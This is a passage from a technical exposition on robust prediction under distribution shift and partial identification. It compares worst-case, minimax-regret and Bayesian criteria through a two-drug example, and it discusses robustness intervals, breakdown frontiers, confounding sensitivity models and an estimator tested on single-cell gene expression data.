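As *a* runs from −3 to 3, the best slope runs from −1 to 2. The midpoint, b₂ = 0.5, minimizes the largest regret. It is at most 1.5 away from the best slope, so its regret is at most 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. The worst-case robust predictor has b₂ = 0, which is 2 away from the best slope if *a* is 3, so its regret can reach 2 × 2² = 8.

When *a* is −3, the lowest possible robust risk is 9.5, even for someone who knows *a*, because the drug's effect is so far from what least squares suggests. The worst-case robust predictor has a risk of 11.5 in this case, compared with 14 for the minimax-regret predictor. However, its risk is also 11.5 when *a* is 3, where a risk of 3.5 was possible.

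The midpoint rule extends to any number of covariates. Under squared loss, the regret of b is a squared distance, weighted by M + Σ, between b and the robust predictor for the true model. If the limit on β* is symmetric, the possible robust predictors come in pairs on opposite sides of a center, and moving b away from the center brings it farther from one member of each pair. The minimax-regret predictor is therefore the center itself, which is the robust predictor for the model whose unidentified part is zero:

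β^S + (M + Σ)⁻¹c^S

This predictor minimizes the same objective as the worst-case robust predictor, except that γ′‖Rᵀb‖² replaces γ′(K + ‖Rᵀb‖)². This removes the kink at Rᵀb = 0, so the slopes in unseen directions shrink toward zero as γ′ grows without having to reach it. It also removes K from the objective, so the choice of predictor doesn't depend on K, although the largest regret still does.

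### Averaging over causal models

A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible values of *a* and minimizes the average robust risk. Since the loss is quadratic, only the average of *a*, written ā, affects the choice. With γ = γ′ = 1, the best second slope is (1 + ā)/2, which would also be best if *a* were known to equal ā.

An ā of 0 gives a slope of 0.5, so a Bayesian whose probabilities are symmetric around zero picks the minimax-regret predictor. Someone who sets ā to 1, and so expects the least-squares slope for the second drug to be right on average, picks anchor regression's slope of 1. The worst-case robust predictor corresponds to an ā of −1, which follows, for example, from a two-thirds chance that *a* is −3 and a one-third chance that it is 3. Few pharmacologists would believe this about a drug that doctors prescribe to lower blood pressure.

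The averages in the table assume that all values of *a* between −3 and 3 are equally likely.

| Predictor | Slopes | Largest robust risk | Largest regret | Average robust risk | Robust risk if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robust | (1.5, 0) | 11.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Minimax regret | (1.5, 0.5) | 14 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Anchor regression | (1.5, 1) | 17.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 18 | 8.5 | 6 | 3 |

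The predictors' average risks differ much less than their largest risks, because most of the average risk comes from uncertainty about *a* that no predictor can remove.

A fully Bayesian analyst would also assign probabilities to the shifts instead of preparing for the largest one. If those probabilities don't depend on *a*, the expected value of E[AAᵀ] replaces M. For example, someone who thought the second dose was equally likely to shift with mean square 1 or not at all would use γ′ = 0.5, which raises the second slope from 0.5 to 0.67 when ā is 0.

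### The case for the worst case

Minimax risk is the natural criterion when harm above a fixed level is unacceptable. If the hospital must withdraw any predictor whose risk could exceed 12, it can use only (1.5, 0) from the table. It cannot use (1.5, 0.5), whose risk could reach 14, even though that predictor is never far from the best possible one.

Kostin and colleagues recommend worst-case robustness for security and safety, where a predictor may face malicious attacks. This argument supports preparing for the worst shift better than it supports preparing for the worst causal model. An attacker who controls the doses can choose the most damaging shift within the limit, but cannot choose how the drug affects blood pressure. Preparing for the worst *a* as well has to be justified by ignorance of *a* or by the size of the possible harm.

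Wald's criterion has long had a reputation for being too pessimistic. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who has noisy estimates of a new policy's effects and must decide how much of the population to expose to it. They prove that, under a mild condition, maximizing guaranteed welfare means keeping the status quo regardless of the data. If the status quo has a known value and the new policy might be harmful, any rule that ever adopts the policy does worse than the status quo in some possible state.

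The worst-case robust predictor uses the records to set the first slope and ignores only the second dose. Kostin and colleagues take the maximum over the causal models that remain after the training distributions are known, whereas Montiel Olea and colleagues take it over every state considered possible before the data arrive. The two sets differ because, as Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, knowing a distribution exactly rules out the states inconsistent with it, but a finite sample ordinarily rules out none.

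Even so, the least favorable model may be one that nobody believes. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports the same complaint about the minimax approach to policy research, where the worst states are often degenerate distributions that are implausible in practice. It suggests updating the worst case once the data are in. That would help with a finite sample, where some models fit better than others, but not with *a*. The hospital would need outside evidence to exclude −3.

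### The case for regret

Dominitz and Manski favor minimax regret because a method with a small largest regret is close to optimal in every possible state. Opocher interprets regret more concretely: if a policymaker has to compensate people for wrong decisions, the largest regret is the most the policymaker could have to pay. On this reading, the hospital could have to compensate for up to 8 units of squared error per patient added by not knowing *a* if it uses (1.5, 0), and up to 4.5 if it uses (1.5, 0.5).

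Regret depends on what information is used to make the best choice. Dominitz and Manski define a state as a pair of populations, the one the training data come from and the one where people use the predictions, so their best choice would be made knowing both the shift and *a*. If *a* is −3 and only the second dose shifts, the best slopes are (2, −1), and (1.5, 0.5) has a regret of 4.75 rather than 4.5.

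Regret also depends on which other options are available, as the statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954. Suppose the hospital's rules forbid second slopes outside the range from −1 to 1. The minimax-regret choice then moves from 0.5 to 0.33, even though 0.5 is still allowed. This happens because the best permitted slope when *a* is 3 is now 1 instead of 2, which lowers the regret in that case. It seems odd that removing slopes nobody was going to use should change the decision. Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the hospital usually considers all linear predictors, so the options are fixed. But the objection still applies whenever someone restricts the class for simplicity or to satisfy a regulator. The minimax-risk and Bayesian choices would both stay the same here.

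Minimax regret is also awkward because it can favor randomizing between two policies over choosing either one. For the treatment whose average effect lay between −0.35 and 0.65, treating everyone has a largest regret of 0.35 and treating no one has a largest regret of 0.65. Treating a random 65% of the population lowers the largest regret to 0.23, and the regret is the same at either end of the range. Manski explains that randomizing helps because it lets the decision maker choose any proportion between treating no one and treating everyone.

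With finite data, the choice of proportion is not unique either. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives an exact minimax-regret rule for choosing between two policies from a sample with normal errors. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if the identified set is wide enough, infinitely many other rules have the same largest regret and can give quite different proportions from the same data. They single out the rule that randomizes least often, since officials may be reluctant to expose a random part of the population to a policy. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) instead uses the average of squared regret over samples as the criterion, which gives large regrets more weight.

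None of this affects the choice of a predictor under squared loss. If the hospital chose its second slope by flipping a coin between 0 and 1, its average robust risk would be 0.5 higher than with a fixed slope of 0.5, whatever *a* is. The minimax-regret predictor is therefore unique and never random.

### The case for averaging

Bayesian averaging lets the hospital use what its pharmacologists believe about the second drug, for example that harm is possible but unlikely. Minimax risk and minimax regret can't account for how likely harm is, because both depend only on which values of *a* are possible.

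The difficulty, as with any identified set, is that the records can never correct those beliefs. Two pharmacologists who set ā to −1 and 1 will prefer second slopes of 0 and 1, however many patients the first two hospitals add. A Bayesian can reply that the other criteria also rest on a judgment, the limits on *a*, that the records cannot correct. And because the loss is quadratic, the pharmacologists have to agree only on the average ā, not on the whole distribution of *a*.

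If they cannot agree even on that, they can use a set of probability distributions and apply minimax to the average risk or regret. Suppose they agree on the variance of *a* and that ā lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case average risk is then smallest when the second slope is 0.5, and the worst-case average regret is smallest when it is 0.75. The two criteria still select different slopes, but the difference is half as large as before.

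*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) finds that, when this compromise is applied to finite data using a set of priors, choosing a rule before seeing the data generally leads to a different decision than choosing an action afterwards. With a single prior, the two approaches agree, because the action that is best on average after seeing the data is also the one the best rule would have prescribed.

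### How much the criterion matters

For the two drugs, the choice between minimax risk and minimax regret matters most when the unseen shift is moderate. Both criteria give a second slope close to 1 when γ′ is near zero and close to 0 when γ′ is very large. The slopes differ most at γ′ = 1/3, where minimax risk gives 0 and minimax regret gives 0.75.

At γ′ = 1, I would need a fixed limit on acceptable harm to prefer (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0.5).

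## Robustness intervals and the assumptions behind them

The hospital's staff will want to know how large the errors of any predictor they install could become. The records don't determine a single value for the robust risk, because it depends on *a*, but with a limit on *a* they determine a range. A predictor's robustness interval runs from its smallest to its largest robust risk over all causal models in the identified set. The term is this reference's own, but the upper end is the worst-case robust risk of Kostin and colleagues.

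The table gives the intervals for four predictors when γ = γ′ = 1 and *a* lies between −3 and 3. One of them always predicts zero, which is the first hospital's average.

| Predictor | Slopes | Robust risk | Robustness interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 2 + (a − 1)² | 2 to 18 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 7 + a² | 7 to 16 |
| Minimax regret | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.75 + (a − 0.5)² | 1.75 to 14 |
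| Worst-case robust | (1.5, 0) | 2.5 + a² | 2.5 to 11.5 |

The hospital's risk could be below the lower end of the interval, because a robust risk is a maximum over shifts. For example, least squares has a risk of 1 if the third hospital doses exactly as the first did.

The width of an interval doesn't measure how good the predictor is. The last predictor in the table and the zero predictor both have intervals of width 9, but the zero predictor's robust risk is 4.5 higher whatever *a* is. One predictor can also be better than another under every model even when their intervals overlap, because both risks depend on the same unknown. To compare two predictors, we should compute the range of the difference between their risks. For least squares minus the zero predictor, the difference is −4 − 2*a*, which lies between −10 and 2. If *a* were known to lie between −1.5 and 1.5, their intervals,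 2 to 8.25 and 7 to 9.25, would still overlap, but least squares would be better by at least 1 under every model.

### Breakdown values

These intervals depend on the limit of 3. If *a* instead lies between −B and B, least squares guarantees a risk of at most 2 + (1 + B)² and the zero predictor guarantees at most 7 + B², so least squares has the better guarantee only when B is below 2.

The conclusion that least squares has the better guarantee has a breakdown value of 2. A breakdown value marks the weakest assumption under which a conclusion still holds. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) describes this as a reversal of the usual order of analysis, because one fixes a conclusion and asks how weak the assumptions can be, rather than choosing assumptions and seeing what follows. The paper generalizes an idea that Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski introduced in 1995.

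Past the breakdown value, the conclusion is unproven but may still be true. With a limit of 3, we cannot show that least squares beats the zero predictor. But *a* is actually 2, and least squares then has a robust risk of 3, against 11 for the zero predictor.

When a conclusion depends on two assumptions, the breakdown value becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. If the second dose shifts with strength γ′, least squares has the better guarantee as long as

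γ′(1 + 2B) < 5

If B = 3, the conclusion follows when γ′ is below 0.71, and if γ′ = 2, it follows only when B is below 0.75.

Masten and Poirier applied the method to data on the wages of former child soldiers in Uganda. Some strong conclusions held even under fairly large failures of an assumption about how each person's wages with and without soldiering are related, but they did not necessarily hold under failures of the assumption that soldiering was as good as randomly assigned. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) used a breakdown frontier to reexamine a 1998 study by Joshua Angrist and William Evans, and found that the conclusions about how family size affects unemployment were highly sensitive to the assumptions about the instrument.

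The data point-identify a breakdown value, which makes it easier to estimate than the quantity it concerns. In the comparison above, the records determine the 4 in −4 − 2a, and the breakdown value is half of that, or 2. If the estimate of 4 has a standard error of 0.2, a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the breakdown value is (4 − 1.645 × 0.2)/2, or about 1.84.

### The limit on the coefficients

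Kostin and colleagues require the practitioner to choose C, the limit on the length of β*, in advance and to make it large enough that it very probably exceeds the true length. In their test on gene expression data, they set K, the greatest possible length of the unidentified part, to 1.

The records cannot determine C, but they can rule out any value smaller than the length of the identified part β^S. For the two drugs that length is 1, so the records rule out C = 0.9 but not C = 1. Adopting the smallest remaining limit would be a mistake. With C = 1, K is zero and *a* has to be 0, so the interval for the predictor (1.5, 0) shrinks to the single value 2.5, although the predictor's true robust risk is 6.5.

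The limit also depends on the units of the covariates. Suppose the hospitals had recorded the second drug in units half as large. Each recorded dose would double and the coefficient would halve. The limit C = √10 would then allow effects from −3 to 3 per new unit, or −6 to 6 per old unit. For the same physical shift, the interval for least squares would run from 2 to 51 instead of 2 to 18.

Even β^S can change with the units. In the earlier case where the second hospital raised both doses together, β^S was (1.5, 1.5). After the change of units, it is (0.6, 1.2), or (0.6, 2.4) in the old units. The data still allow the same causal models, but a different subset of them now satisfies the limit on length.

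Dividing each covariate by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but the limit then depends on how much the doctors at the first hospital varied each dose. For a drug they prescribed at nearly equal doses to all patients, the same limit would allow a much larger effect per milligram.

With many covariates, a limit on length can also be a poor summary of what people know. A length of 3 allows a hundred coefficients of 0.3 or a single coefficient of 3. If only one of those covariates shifts, with mean square 1, the risk of a predictor that ignores it rises by at most 0.09 in the first case and 9 in the second. An expert who believes that every effect is small should therefore limit each coefficient separately. For *a*, the pharmacologists could do this directly, perhaps from trials of similar drugs.

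### The limit on test shifts

Kostin and colleagues also take as given the matrix M, which limits the test shifts. For someone who knows nothing about the shifts, they suggest a conservative M that allows large shifts in every direction. Such a choice can make the interval too wide to be useful. Choosing γ′ = 10 when 1 is enough raises the upper end of the interval for least squares from 18 to 162.

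Anchor regression and DRIG scale up the differences observed between environments, which can make the robustness interval too narrow. For the first two hospitals, this would set γ′ to zero and reduce the interval for least squares to a single point.

The staff can correct this limit using the third hospital's dosing records before any outcomes arrive. If the records show a mean square of 2.5 for the second dose, compared with 1 at the first hospital, the staff need γ′ = 1.5, and the interval for least squares runs from 2 to 26.

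### Beyond the observed range

The shift model assumes that the outcome is linear in the covariates, however far they move. Without linearity, even the average outcome at given covariate values is unknown where there are no training data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, bound this average by assuming that its slope with respect to the covariates stays within the range found in the data.

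For one covariate, let s_min and s_max be the smallest and largest slopes of the function f within the observed range. From any observed point x₀, the function can then rise by at least s_min and at most s_max per unit. At a point x to the right of the data, this gives

f(x₀) + s_min(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + s_max(x − x₀)

This holds for every x₀, so we take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. With several covariates, Pfister and Bühlmann limit the slope in each direction separately. They prove that the bounds cannot be tightened on a closed and bounded domain, because functions that satisfy the assumption come arbitrarily close to each bound.

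Suppose that the average response to a dose x is 4x − x² for doses between 0 and 1.5, and that nobody has received more. The slope falls from 4 at the lowest dose to 1 at the highest, where the response is 3.75. If the slope stays between 1 and 4 at higher doses, the response at a dose of 2.5 must lie between 3.75 + 1 = 4.75 and 3.75 + 4 = 7.75.

The midpoint, 6.25, has the smallest worst-case squared error. It is at most 1.5 from the true average, so it adds at most 2.25 to the risk at that dose. How ordinary methods extrapolate depends on how they are built. Tree-based methods predict a constant beyond the data, here 3.75, which adds between 1 and 16 to the risk. A straight line continuing at the last slope predicts 4.75 and adds between 0 and 9.

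Pfister and Bühlmann also allow limits on higher derivatives, and the choice of which derivative to limit can greatly change the result. The second derivative of 4x − x² is −2 throughout the observed range. If we assume that it stays −2 beyond that range, the response at 2.5 is exactly 3.75, which lies outside the first interval. Both assumptions fit the data perfectly but give incompatible predictions one unit past the last observation. A doctor who knows that the drug's effect levels off and reverses at high doses would reject the first assumption, but that knowledge would have to come from outside these data.

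Pfister and Bühlmann tested the first-order version on two data sets, predicting the leaf mass of trees from their crown area and the age of abalone from body measurements. They divided the data into eight parts by crown area or shell length, withheld one part at a time, and built intervals meant to contain 80% of the outcomes. Standard methods covered less than 80% on some withheld parts, while the adjusted intervals kept their coverage but were somewhat too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence for the assumption, though they call it "uncheckable". Withholding large trees tests how well the method extrapolates to sizes that someone has measured, so it is weaker evidence about trees larger than any in the data. Intervals that are too wide may also keep their coverage even when the assumption fails.

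These bounds don't detect hidden confounding. If all the variables at the first hospital are normally distributed, the average outcome there is exactly 2X₁ + X₂. Its slopes are constant, so the extrapolation bounds have zero width everywhere, even though the second drug's effect could be anything. To cover that uncertainty, one has to assume a limit on the causal effect or the confounding.

### Limits on hidden confounding

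In the two-drug example, the confounding covariance is (1, 1 − *a*). The first entry is known because the second hospital identified the first drug's effect, so we can bound the second entry relative to it. If the confounding of the second dose is at most twice as strong as that of the first, *a* lies between −1 and 3, and the interval for least squares runs from 2 to 6. Least squares beats the zero predictor as long as *a* is above −2, so the confounding of the second dose may be up to three times as strong. A doctor may find this ratio easier to judge than a limit on the length of β*, but the comparison is only useful if doctors choose the two doses for similar reasons.

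This limit centers the range for *a* on 1, the least-squares slope, instead of on 0, as the limit on length does. If unseen shifts are strong, this change moves the second slope of the worst-case robust predictor from 0 to nearly 1.

Other methods let the analyst relax the assumption of no hidden confounding gradually. Fan, Park and Xu (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport*, start from the outcome distributions that this assumption implies and let the true ones lie within a chosen Wasserstein distance of them. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the two clinics of the earlier section, the assumption implied a mean of 0.7 with treatment and 0.4 without, and so an effect of 0.3. If each true distribution may lie up to 0.1 away, the effect is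 between 0.1 and 0.5, and it is certain to be positive as long as the allowed distance is below 0.15. Fan and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the worst-case value changes continuously with the allowed distance, so an analyst who sets the distance slightly too low will not miss a sudden jump.

Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, instead limits the share of the population for which an assumption may fail. In an experiment that encourages people to vote, for example, one might assume that the encouragement causes at most 5% of people to stay home. For discrete variables, the method computes sharp bounds on the effect for each share, and a robustness value, which is the share at which the sign of the effect is no longer certain. The same idea applies to the earlier survey, in which 80% of people answered and 60%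 of those said yes. If nonrespondents resemble respondents, a majority of the population would say yes. That conclusion holds unless the assumption fails for at least a sixth of the population, which is five sixths of the nonrespondents.

### Risk scores under unobserved confounding

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how strongly a hidden confounder can affect who receives a treatment. It assumes that a person's odds of treatment given everything that influenced the decision differ by at most a factor of Γ from their odds given the recorded covariates alone. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

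Suppose an agency finds housing for half of the people with a certain survey profile, and 40% of those it does not house later have a bad outcome. We want to know what share of all the people with this profile would have a bad outcome without housing. The agency observes that outcome only for the people it did not house, so a risk score for everyone must account for a shift between them and the people it housed.

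The usual correction weights each unhoused person by one over the probability of going unhoused. Based on the survey alone, that probability is 1/2, so every weight is 2. With Γ = 2, the true probability can be between 1/3 and 2/3, so the weights can be between 1.5 and 3. They must still average 2, because the unhoused half has to represent the whole population. The share with a bad outcome can therefore range from 30%, if people with bad outcomes have a weight of 1.5 and the others about 2.33, to 55%, if people with bad outcomes have a weight of 2.75 and the others 1.5.

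| Assumption | Share with a bad outcome without help |
|---|---|
| No hidden confounding (Γ = 1) | 40% |
| Γ = 2 | 30% to 55% |
| No limit on Γ | 20% to 70% |

The conclusion that fewer than half would have a bad outcome no longer holds at Γ = 1.5. At Γ = 2, a risk score of 0.4 for this group has an expected squared error between 0.22 and 0.27. A score of 0.5 has an expected squared error of exactly 0.25 whatever the true share is, so here too a narrow interval doesn't mean a good predictor.

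Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, use this model to learn scores for allocating scarce help such as housing. Caseworkers often act on things they learn in conversation and never record. Edmonds and colleagues choose the score that fits best under the least favorable weights that satisfy four constraints, including the limit Γ, the requirement on the average weight, and a requirement that the weighted group have the same recorded covariates as the whole population. Without this last requirement, an age group that makes up half of the population could, for example, make up three quarters of the weighted group.

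The fourth constraint is the assumption that the caseworkers' unrecorded knowledge helped them, on average, find the people most at risk. In the housing example, this means that the unhoused were better off than they looked, so the share with a bad outcome is at least 40%. With Γ = 2, the range narrows to 40–55%.

Edmonds and colleagues tested the method on 15 public classification data sets, simulating who received help. Among people with the same recorded covariates, those who would do well without help had e²ˢ times the odds of going without it, where s sets the strength of the confounding. This factor is about 7 at s = 1 and 55 at s = 2. They trained each method on 1,500 cases per data set and tested it on 500. The table gives the average gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies.

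| Method | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 0.061 | 0.146 | 0.253 |
| Doubly robust (weighting plus an outcome model) | 0.066 | 0.139 | 0.235 |
| First two constraints, Γ = e | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.215 |
| First two constraints, Γ = e⁴ | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| All four constraints, Γ = e | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.211 |
| All four constraints, Γ = e⁴ | 0.115 | 0.131 | 0.167 |

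Their main results are that using all four constraints reduces error by up to 28.9% compared with the doubly robust method (from 0.235 to 0.167) and by up to 9.8% compared with the first two constraints alone (from 0.132 to 0.119). The extra constraints help most when Γ is set too high for the actual confounding. With no confounding and Γ = e⁴, they cut the error from 0.211 to 0.115, although ordinary weighting has an even lower error. At s = 2 and the same Γ, the first two constraints alone do slightly better than all four.

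Robustness did not recover the lost information. At s = 2, even the best of these scores fit the test data barely better than assigning everyone a score of 0.5.

The method did best with Γ between eˢ and e²ˢ. Edmonds and colleagues could calculate this range because they had created the confounding themselves, but a housing agency doesn't know s and must ask experts for Γ. The assumption about the caseworkers is also risky. When the simulated caseworkers instead favored people who would have done well anyway, the error at s = 1 and Γ = e was 0.149 with all four constraints, 0.111 without the fourth, and 0.137 with ordinary weighting. The false assumption therefore made the robust method less accurate than ordinary weighting, which has no protection against confounding.

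### Intervals and point estimates

None of these limits can be tested, but reporting a single number requires a stronger assumption that can't be tested either. Someone who reports a robust risk of 2 for least squares has assumed that *a* is 1, meaning that the second dose is unconfounded, and there is no way to check this from the records. An interval that allows *a* = 1 along with other values is correct whenever the single number is, and often when it isn't.

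This argument holds only if the interval's assumption includes the one behind the single number as a special case, and a limit on coefficients may not. If the pharmacologists decided that *a* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the interval for least squares would run from 2.25 to 4.25 and exclude 2. Masten and Poirier avoid this problem by nesting their relaxations, from the point-identifying assumptions at one end to no assumptions at the other.

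Intervals can also mislead. Readers may take "2 to 18" for a confidence interval, but no sampling procedure guarantees that it contains the true value. With a limit of 1.5 on the size of *a*, the interval for the predictor (1.5, 0) runs from 2.5 to 4.75. The true value is 6.5, so the interval would miss it however many patients the hospitals added. An analyst who wants to show that least squares beats the zero predictor can pick a limit of 1.9 rather than 2.1, and no data will contradict the choice.

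Reporting the breakdown value makes this harder to hide, because readers can compare it with their own limit. Duarte objects that people debating assumptions too often treat them as either defensible or not, when it is more useful to ask how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. But how reassuring the breakdown value sounds can depend on the scale used to report it. Least squares stops beating the zero predictor when *a* falls to −2. At that point, the second dose is three times as confounded as the first, and its correlation with the outcome noise is 0.90. These three numbers describe the same causal model, but a correlation of 0.90 sounds much less plausible than an effect of −2.

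*Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) recommends reporting the standard estimate, the identified set and the breakdown point together, with an observed benchmark to help interpret them. For least squares, the hospital could report a robust risk of 2 if the second dose is unconfounded, and 2 to 18 if the drug's effect is at most 3 in either direction. It could add that least squares beats the zero predictor unless the second dose is at least three times as confounded as the first. The range of 2 to 18 is worth including only if the pharmacologists can defend the limit of 3 on grounds other than these records. If they can't, the breakdown point is more useful because it doesn't require choosing a limit.

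## Estimation and tests on gene expression data

The earlier calculations used exact population means, but a hospital has only samples, so it must estimate the directions in which its training environments shifted and the causal coefficients along them. Kostin and colleagues give an algorithm for this and test it on simulated data and on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

### The estimator step by step

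The user supplies a matrix of expected test shifts, the strengths γ and γ′, and the limit C on the length of β*. The algorithm first estimates the seen directions S. For every training environment *e*, it takes the sample covariance matrix and the sample mean μₑ of the covariates, and adds up the differences from the reference environment:

Σₑ (Covₑ − Cov₀ + μₑμₑᵀ − μ₀μ₀ᵀ)

The range of this matrix is the estimate of S. For the two hospitals, the population version has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), so S contains only changes in the first dose.

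The second step estimates β^S, the identified part of the coefficients. The algorithm runs anchor regression with a very large penalty, or DRIG if the environments also differ in variance, and projects the result onto the estimated S. For the two drugs, the projection turns anchor regression's limiting slopes of (1, 1) into (1, 0).

Next, the algorithm projects the user's shift matrix onto S and onto the directions orthogonal to S. It uses the two projections to build M̂_seen and R̂R̂ᵀ, which cover the seen and unseen parts of the test shift, respectively. A shift that is partly seen and partly unseen contributes to both, which gives the larger, more conservative robustness set mentioned earlier. A user who knows nothing about the test shifts can let R̂R̂ᵀ cover everything outside S.

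The last step finds the slopes b that minimize

(1/n₀) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − bᵀXᵢ)² + γ(β̂^S − b)ᵀM̂_seen(β̂^S − b) + γ′(K̂ + ‖R̂R̂ᵀb‖)²

The sum runs over the n₀ cases in the reference environment, and K̂ is √(C² − ‖β̂^S‖²). All three terms are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The first term must be an average, as it is in the paper's consistency proof. The paper's algorithm listing uses a plain sum instead, which would make the two penalties almost irrelevant with 10,000 cases.

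Kostin and colleagues prove that, for fixed γ, γ′ and C, the estimate converges to the worst-case robust predictor as the sample sizes grow. The proof requires finite second moments, no exact linear dependence among the covariates, and a search over a bounded region with the true minimizer in its interior. The demanding condition is that the estimates of M_seen, RRᵀ and β^S must also be consistent. When environments differ only in their averages, the estimated directions are consistent if the user knows the dimension of S. The consistency of β̂^S depends on a property of anchor regression that Kostin and colleagues call a conjecture. The theorem gives neither a rate of convergence nor a standard error, so a hospital couldn't use it to compute a confidence interval for its guaranteed risk.

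### Counting the seen directions

Sampling error makes an unshifted direction look slightly shifted, as it did for the generalized causal Dantzig. The matrix from the first step then has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so an algorithm that looked for exact zeros would find no unseen directions and drop the third term of the loss.

The user therefore has to decide how many eigenvalues reflect real shifts. Kostin and colleagues mention that this is possible when the user knows the rank of each shift, for example because the environments differ only in their averages and each adds at most one direction. It is also possible when the eigenvalues that reflect real shifts are so much larger than the rest that a cutoff separates them.

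A small but real shift is harder to handle, as when the third hospital raises the second dose by only 0.1 units. Econometricians call an instrument weak if it barely changes the covariate, as here. With 100 patients per hospital, the difference in average doses has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the shift. The estimate of the drug's effect divides by this difference, so it is erratic and tends toward the confounded least-squares slope.

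If the user counts the direction as seen, the predictor follows the erratic estimate without a penalty for its uncertainty. If the user counts it as unseen, the predictor ignores the third hospital's data and relies on the pharmacologists' limit of 3. With 100 patients per hospital, the second choice is better, since a rough calculation gives the data's estimate a margin of error of about 5. With 10,000 patients, the margin is about 0.5 and the first choice is better. For sample sizes in between, both choices discard useful information. Consistency doesn't solve this problem, because at every sample size some shifts are too weak to detect. Very short identified sets caused the same problem for confidence intervals.

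The harm also depends on how the user chooses the shift matrix M̂_seen. If the user scales the observed differences between environments, as DRIG does, a weakly shifted direction gets little weight, so an error in its coefficient does little harm unless γ is large. If the user takes the matrix from elsewhere, the error can get full weight.

Counting directions becomes harder as covariates are added. For example, if the covariates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and two environments have 10,000 cases each, sampling error alone gives the difference between the two covariance matrices eigenvalues of up to roughly 0.04 with three covariates and 0.7 with 622, by a standard approximation from random matrix theory. Sampling error could therefore hide a shift among 622 covariates that would be easy to detect among three.

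### Simulations with known and weak shifts

The simulation by Kostin and colleagues described earlier avoids this difficulty. Its six random shifts in the averages span six dimensions, so the rank of S is known. They also gave their estimator the true γ′ and the true matrix of seen shifts, and they fixed the length of the causal coefficients at 10. The estimator had to find only the directions and the identified coefficients, so its near-optimal risk shows how well it performs when the user's inputs are correct.

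A simulation by Yang and colleagues shows how a weak shift affects anchor regression and DRIG. The outcome is 2X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is an effect of the outcome. An observed anchor, equal to −1, 0 or 1, moves X₂ by 0.3 per unit and accounts for only about 1.4% of the variance of X₂. In the test data, the effect of the outcome on X₂ changes. The table gives each method's largest error over three such changes, averaged over 100 repetitions.

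| Method | Worst test error | Distance from the causal coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.85 | 0.86 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.80 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.37 |
| Causal coefficients | 4.01 | 0 |

With unlimited data and an unlimited penalty, anchor regression would recover the causal coefficients in this design. It fell well short of this even though Yang and colleagues gave each method the tuning value that did best on the test data. They attribute the gap to the weak anchor.

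### Three genes at a time

For their main experiment, Kostin and colleagues used measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 single cells from K562, a line of human leukemia cells. Some of the cells were unperturbed. In each of the others, researchers had used CRISPR interference to reduce the activity of one gene.

Kostin and colleagues picked 28 genes that were always active in the unperturbed cells and predicted each one from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set contained 10,691 unperturbed cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three covariate genes had been suppressed. There was one training set for each combination of target gene and suppressed gene, 84 in total.

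Cells with perturbations of the other two covariate genes, which were not seen in training, made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test set. The rest had the same perturbation as in training. To vary the strength of the shift, Kostin and colleagues also restricted the test set to the perturbed cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to normal, starting with the closest 10%.

With no unseen perturbations, anchor regression and DRIG predicted best. When 33%, 67% or 100% of the perturbations were unseen, the worst-case robust estimator predicted best, least squares came second, and anchor regression and DRIG did worse than both. The gap between these last two methods and the worst-case robust estimator widened as the unseen share grew. As the perturbations became stronger, the worst-case robust estimator's error stayed fairly stable, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based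 methods rose considerably.

The comparison also included invariant causal prediction, which looks for covariates whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment. Kostin and colleagues show all the errors only as curves and don't rank this method separately in the text.

The theory can explain why anchor regression and DRIG did worse than least squares. In the two-drug example, anchor regression also did worse than least squares when the doses were correlated, and the three genes here are probably correlated with one another because they were chosen for their correlation with the same target.

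Kostin and colleagues fixed the tuning parameters instead of choosing them from the data. They set the shift strength to 50 for the worst-case robust estimator, anchor regression and DRIG, and set K to 1 and the shift matrix to the identity. They ran invariant causal prediction with tests at the 5% level. They do not list the rank of S among their settings, though it matters a lot with only 20 perturbed cells. For three uncorrelated covariates, sampling error in a covariance matrix estimated from 20 cells can produce eigenvalues of around half a covariate's variance.

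With a strength of 50 and K = 1, the estimator probably passed the threshold beyond which it stops using the unseen directions. If it found one seen direction, it would then predict from a single combination of the three genes. Its advantage might come from smaller slopes, which make any predictor less sensitive to shifts, rather than from correctly separating seen from unseen directions. The experiment did not include a comparison with ridge regression, which shrinks all the slopes toward zero and could distinguish these explanations.

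The theory did not guarantee this result. Suppressing a gene can replace its natural variation instead of adding an independent shift, which would violate the shift model. The estimator still did well, which Kostin and colleagues call surprising.

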